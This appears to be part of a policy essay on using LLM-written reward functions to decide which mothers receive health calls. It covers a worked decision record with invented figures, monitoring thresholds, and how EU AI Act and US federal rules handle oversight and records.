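*PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a tool that lets health workers type requests themselves. For each request, Gemini Pro writes four reward functions. The software simulates the results ten times, with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks, and the language model picks the function that best fits the request. The worker then sees, by group, who would get calls and who would be engaged, next to the results of the default reward.

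The tool is based on the Decision-Language Model but ranks mothers by Whittle index, which is much quicker to compute than that system's neural networks. It also stores the indices and reuses them when a new function gives a mother the same reward as an earlier one. Together these changes make the tool about five times faster, so a worker can try several wordings in one sitting.

Verma and colleagues say that the tool helps to decentralise planning, but they don't cover conflicting requests from workers. Suppose one worker asks the tool to prioritise low-income mothers and another asks it to prioritise older mothers, and both draw on the same 1,000 calls. If the software follows the latest request, the last worker to enter one sets the priority. If each of ten workers controls 100 calls, they don't have to agree, but a low-income mother's chance of a call depends on which worker's list she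 is on.

The software could also combine the requests, as the Social Choice Language Model does with clauses. Then the person who picks the welfare function may have more influence than the people making the requests. In the 100-call example, the choice of function alone determined whether low-income mothers got no calls or 71. Verma and colleagues leave this choice to the user, so if the user is one of the two workers, she can pick whichever function favours her own request. The official should choose the function beforehand, and should also decide whether a clause requested by several workers counts once or once per worker.

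In the simplest arrangement, field workers use the tool to make proposals and the official approves them. Kong and colleagues would accept requests from field staff or policymakers, without ranking one above the other. The requests they give as examples are temporary, such as a priority for "this quarter" or extra air marshals on the London route during the Olympics. A reward function stays in effect after the quarter ends, so every approval needs an end date.

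### A record of the decision

This is how a programme might fill in a record for "prioritise low-income mothers". All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Sentence | "Prioritise low-income mothers", from the programme director, 5 October |
| Who is in the group | Mothers with no income, or an income of up to 5,000 |
| What benefit counts | Weeks in which a mother is engaged |
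| Comparison and limit | The default reward; the total number of engaged weeks that calls add may fall by at most 3% |
| Function | 2 points for each week that a low-income mother is engaged, 1 for any other mother; 1,000 calls a week, at most one per mother |
| Source of the code | Name and version of the language model, the full prompt, and the analyst's corrections |
| Alternatives rejected | A weight of 3 (total falls by 4%); reserving 40% of calls (total falls by 10%); counting incomes up to 10,000 as low (covers most mothers) |
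| Test results over 12 weeks | Calls to low-income mothers rise from 167 to 275 a week. Engaged weeks added by calls rise from 800 to 1,110 for low-income mothers and fall from 4,500 to 4,080 for the others. The total falls by 2% |
| Known weakness | Few past calls to low-income mothers who share a phone |
| Signatures | The director, for the goal and the 3% limit; the analyst, for the function and the tests |
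| End date | 28 December, unless the director renews it |

The director and the analyst both sign because the director can't vouch for the code and the analyst has no authority to decide what other mothers may lose. The director's limit covers only the total, which falls by just 2% in the test results. Mothers who don't have low incomes lose 9% of what the calls used to add for them, so the director may want to set a second limit on their loss before she signs.

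The rejected alternatives are useful later. If the number of calls changes, a weight of 3 might no longer break the 3% limit, and a new director who knows why her predecessor rejected that weight can have it tested again.

A signature doesn't prove that anyone is watching the system afterwards. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about organisation charts. It calls for deployers to name a reviewer and specify what would make that person intervene and whom they would then contact. A programme could add these details to the record.

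### What to monitor

The thresholds below are examples, and each programme should set its own.

| Monitor | Review the objective if |
|---|---|
| Total benefit | Calls achieve much less than the tests predicted |
| Each group's benefit | Low-income mothers gain less than half of what the tests predicted, or another group loses more than the director accepted |
| Population | The proportion of mothers with low incomes changes by a quarter, or the programme starts enrolling women in a new district |
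| Overrides and appeals | Staff replace more than 5% of the names, or several of them give the same reason |
| Software and budget | The programme changes the prediction model, the data fields or the number of calls |

Benefit is the hardest of these to measure, because a woman who listens after a call might have listened anyway. One solution is to pick 50 of the 1,000 selected women at random each week and give their calls to the next 50 on the list. After 12 weeks, the programme would have 600 women whom the software selected but nobody called. Comparing them with the women who did get calls would show the average effect of a call on engagement the next week to within about 4 percentage points. About 165 of the 600 would have low incomes, so the margin for that group would be about 8 points. If all the benefit comes in the week after the call, the test results in the record imply an effect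 of about 33 points for low-income mothers, so the programme would notice if the true effect were half that.

Appeals will reveal less than they do in a housing system. A mother who doesn't get a call usually doesn't know that the software considered her, so she has no reason to appeal. In the 2021 field study, though, women could request a call themselves. If many of these requests came from women whom the software ranked low, that would suggest that the objective misses a need. A low number of overrides could mean that the list is good or that staff have stopped checking it.

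The programme also needs a rule for which changes require a new signature. It is better to base this rule on how much the list of people changes than on how much the code changes, since the 2023 correction to the lung score left blood type's nominal weight at five points and still changed who got transplants. The analyst can correct a function that doesn't match the signed reading, as long as they tell the director the same day. Any other change that affects more than, say, 5% of the names goes back to the director for a new signature.

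### The EU AI Act

European and American rules show what the law requires of public programmes that allocate resources in ways similar to ARMMAN's, although they do not govern its calls in India.

According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's AI Act classes as "high-risk" systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, and systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services. Examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include ranking applicants for social housing, allocating limited hours of home care, and prioritising patients in emergency departments. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the category unless someone uses its output to prioritise access. ARMMAN's weekly list does prioritise, so a similar list used by a European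 health authority would probably be covered if the calls count as an essential service. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the Commission's guidelines on this category as a draft, so the boundaries could still change.

As of October 2026, the duties for these systems don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

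From then on, several articles of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, will matter to an allocation programme:

- **Oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it.
- **Use and records.** Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. If the organisation has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or rights, it must suspend it. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy.
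- **Effects on rights.** Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the risks to each affected group before first use. They must also plan how to handle complaints, and update the assessment when circumstances change.

The most direct requirement about the objective is in Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation. The provider, usually the organisation that develops the system, must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. It must also give the reasons for key design choices, include signed and dated test reports, and describe later changes. The function, weight and test results in the example record would probably belong in this documentation.

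Annex IV doesn't require a record of the original sentence, the readings the programme rejected, or the name of the person who chose the weight. It does require a record of trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's own requirements, which need not include trade-offs between low-income mothers and everyone else. Article 14 has a similar gap. It lets an overseer reject the system's output "in any particular situation", so she could replace any name on the list without anyone having to ask whether the weight was right.

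The Omnibus does make it easier to monitor for bias. It lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers of these systems already had this permission. Researchers needed to know patients' race to find the bias in American hospital software.

### US federal rules

In the United States, the main rules come from a memo that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. ML Strategies (2025) lists access to housing and other programmes among the decisions covered, and Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it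 says* quotes the memo's entry on allocating care under public insurance.

Agencies must test such systems before using them, have a plan to discontinue any that perform badly, and stop using a system if they can't reduce its risks adequately. They can waive some requirements, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that they must disclose waivers publicly. The deadline for compliance passed in April 2026. The memo lets agency heads delegate responsibility for accepting a risk, so an agency can name a signatory, but it includes no guidance on how that person should weigh one group's benefit against another's. It also gives the public no rights, so a family that a system ranks too low probably couldn't enforce the memo in court.

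The rules on keeping the typed request are loose as well. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. A prompt can become one if the agency relies on it in a decision. Even then, it may count as an "intermediary" record, which the agency may destroy once the next record exists. An agency might therefore keep the finished objective function but discard the request it came from.

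Whether these safeguards apply depends on what "principal basis" means. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, explained its interpretation. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that AI output generally isn't the principal basis if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting it. If the official approves the output without checking the underlying record, the use is high-impact.

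OPM's guidance covers only hiring, but the same test would work badly for allocation, because a reviewer who sees only the names on a list can't notice who is missing from it. The doctors in the hospital study could examine each patient's full record, and that access might have kept the software out of the high-impact category, yet they corrected little or none of its bias.
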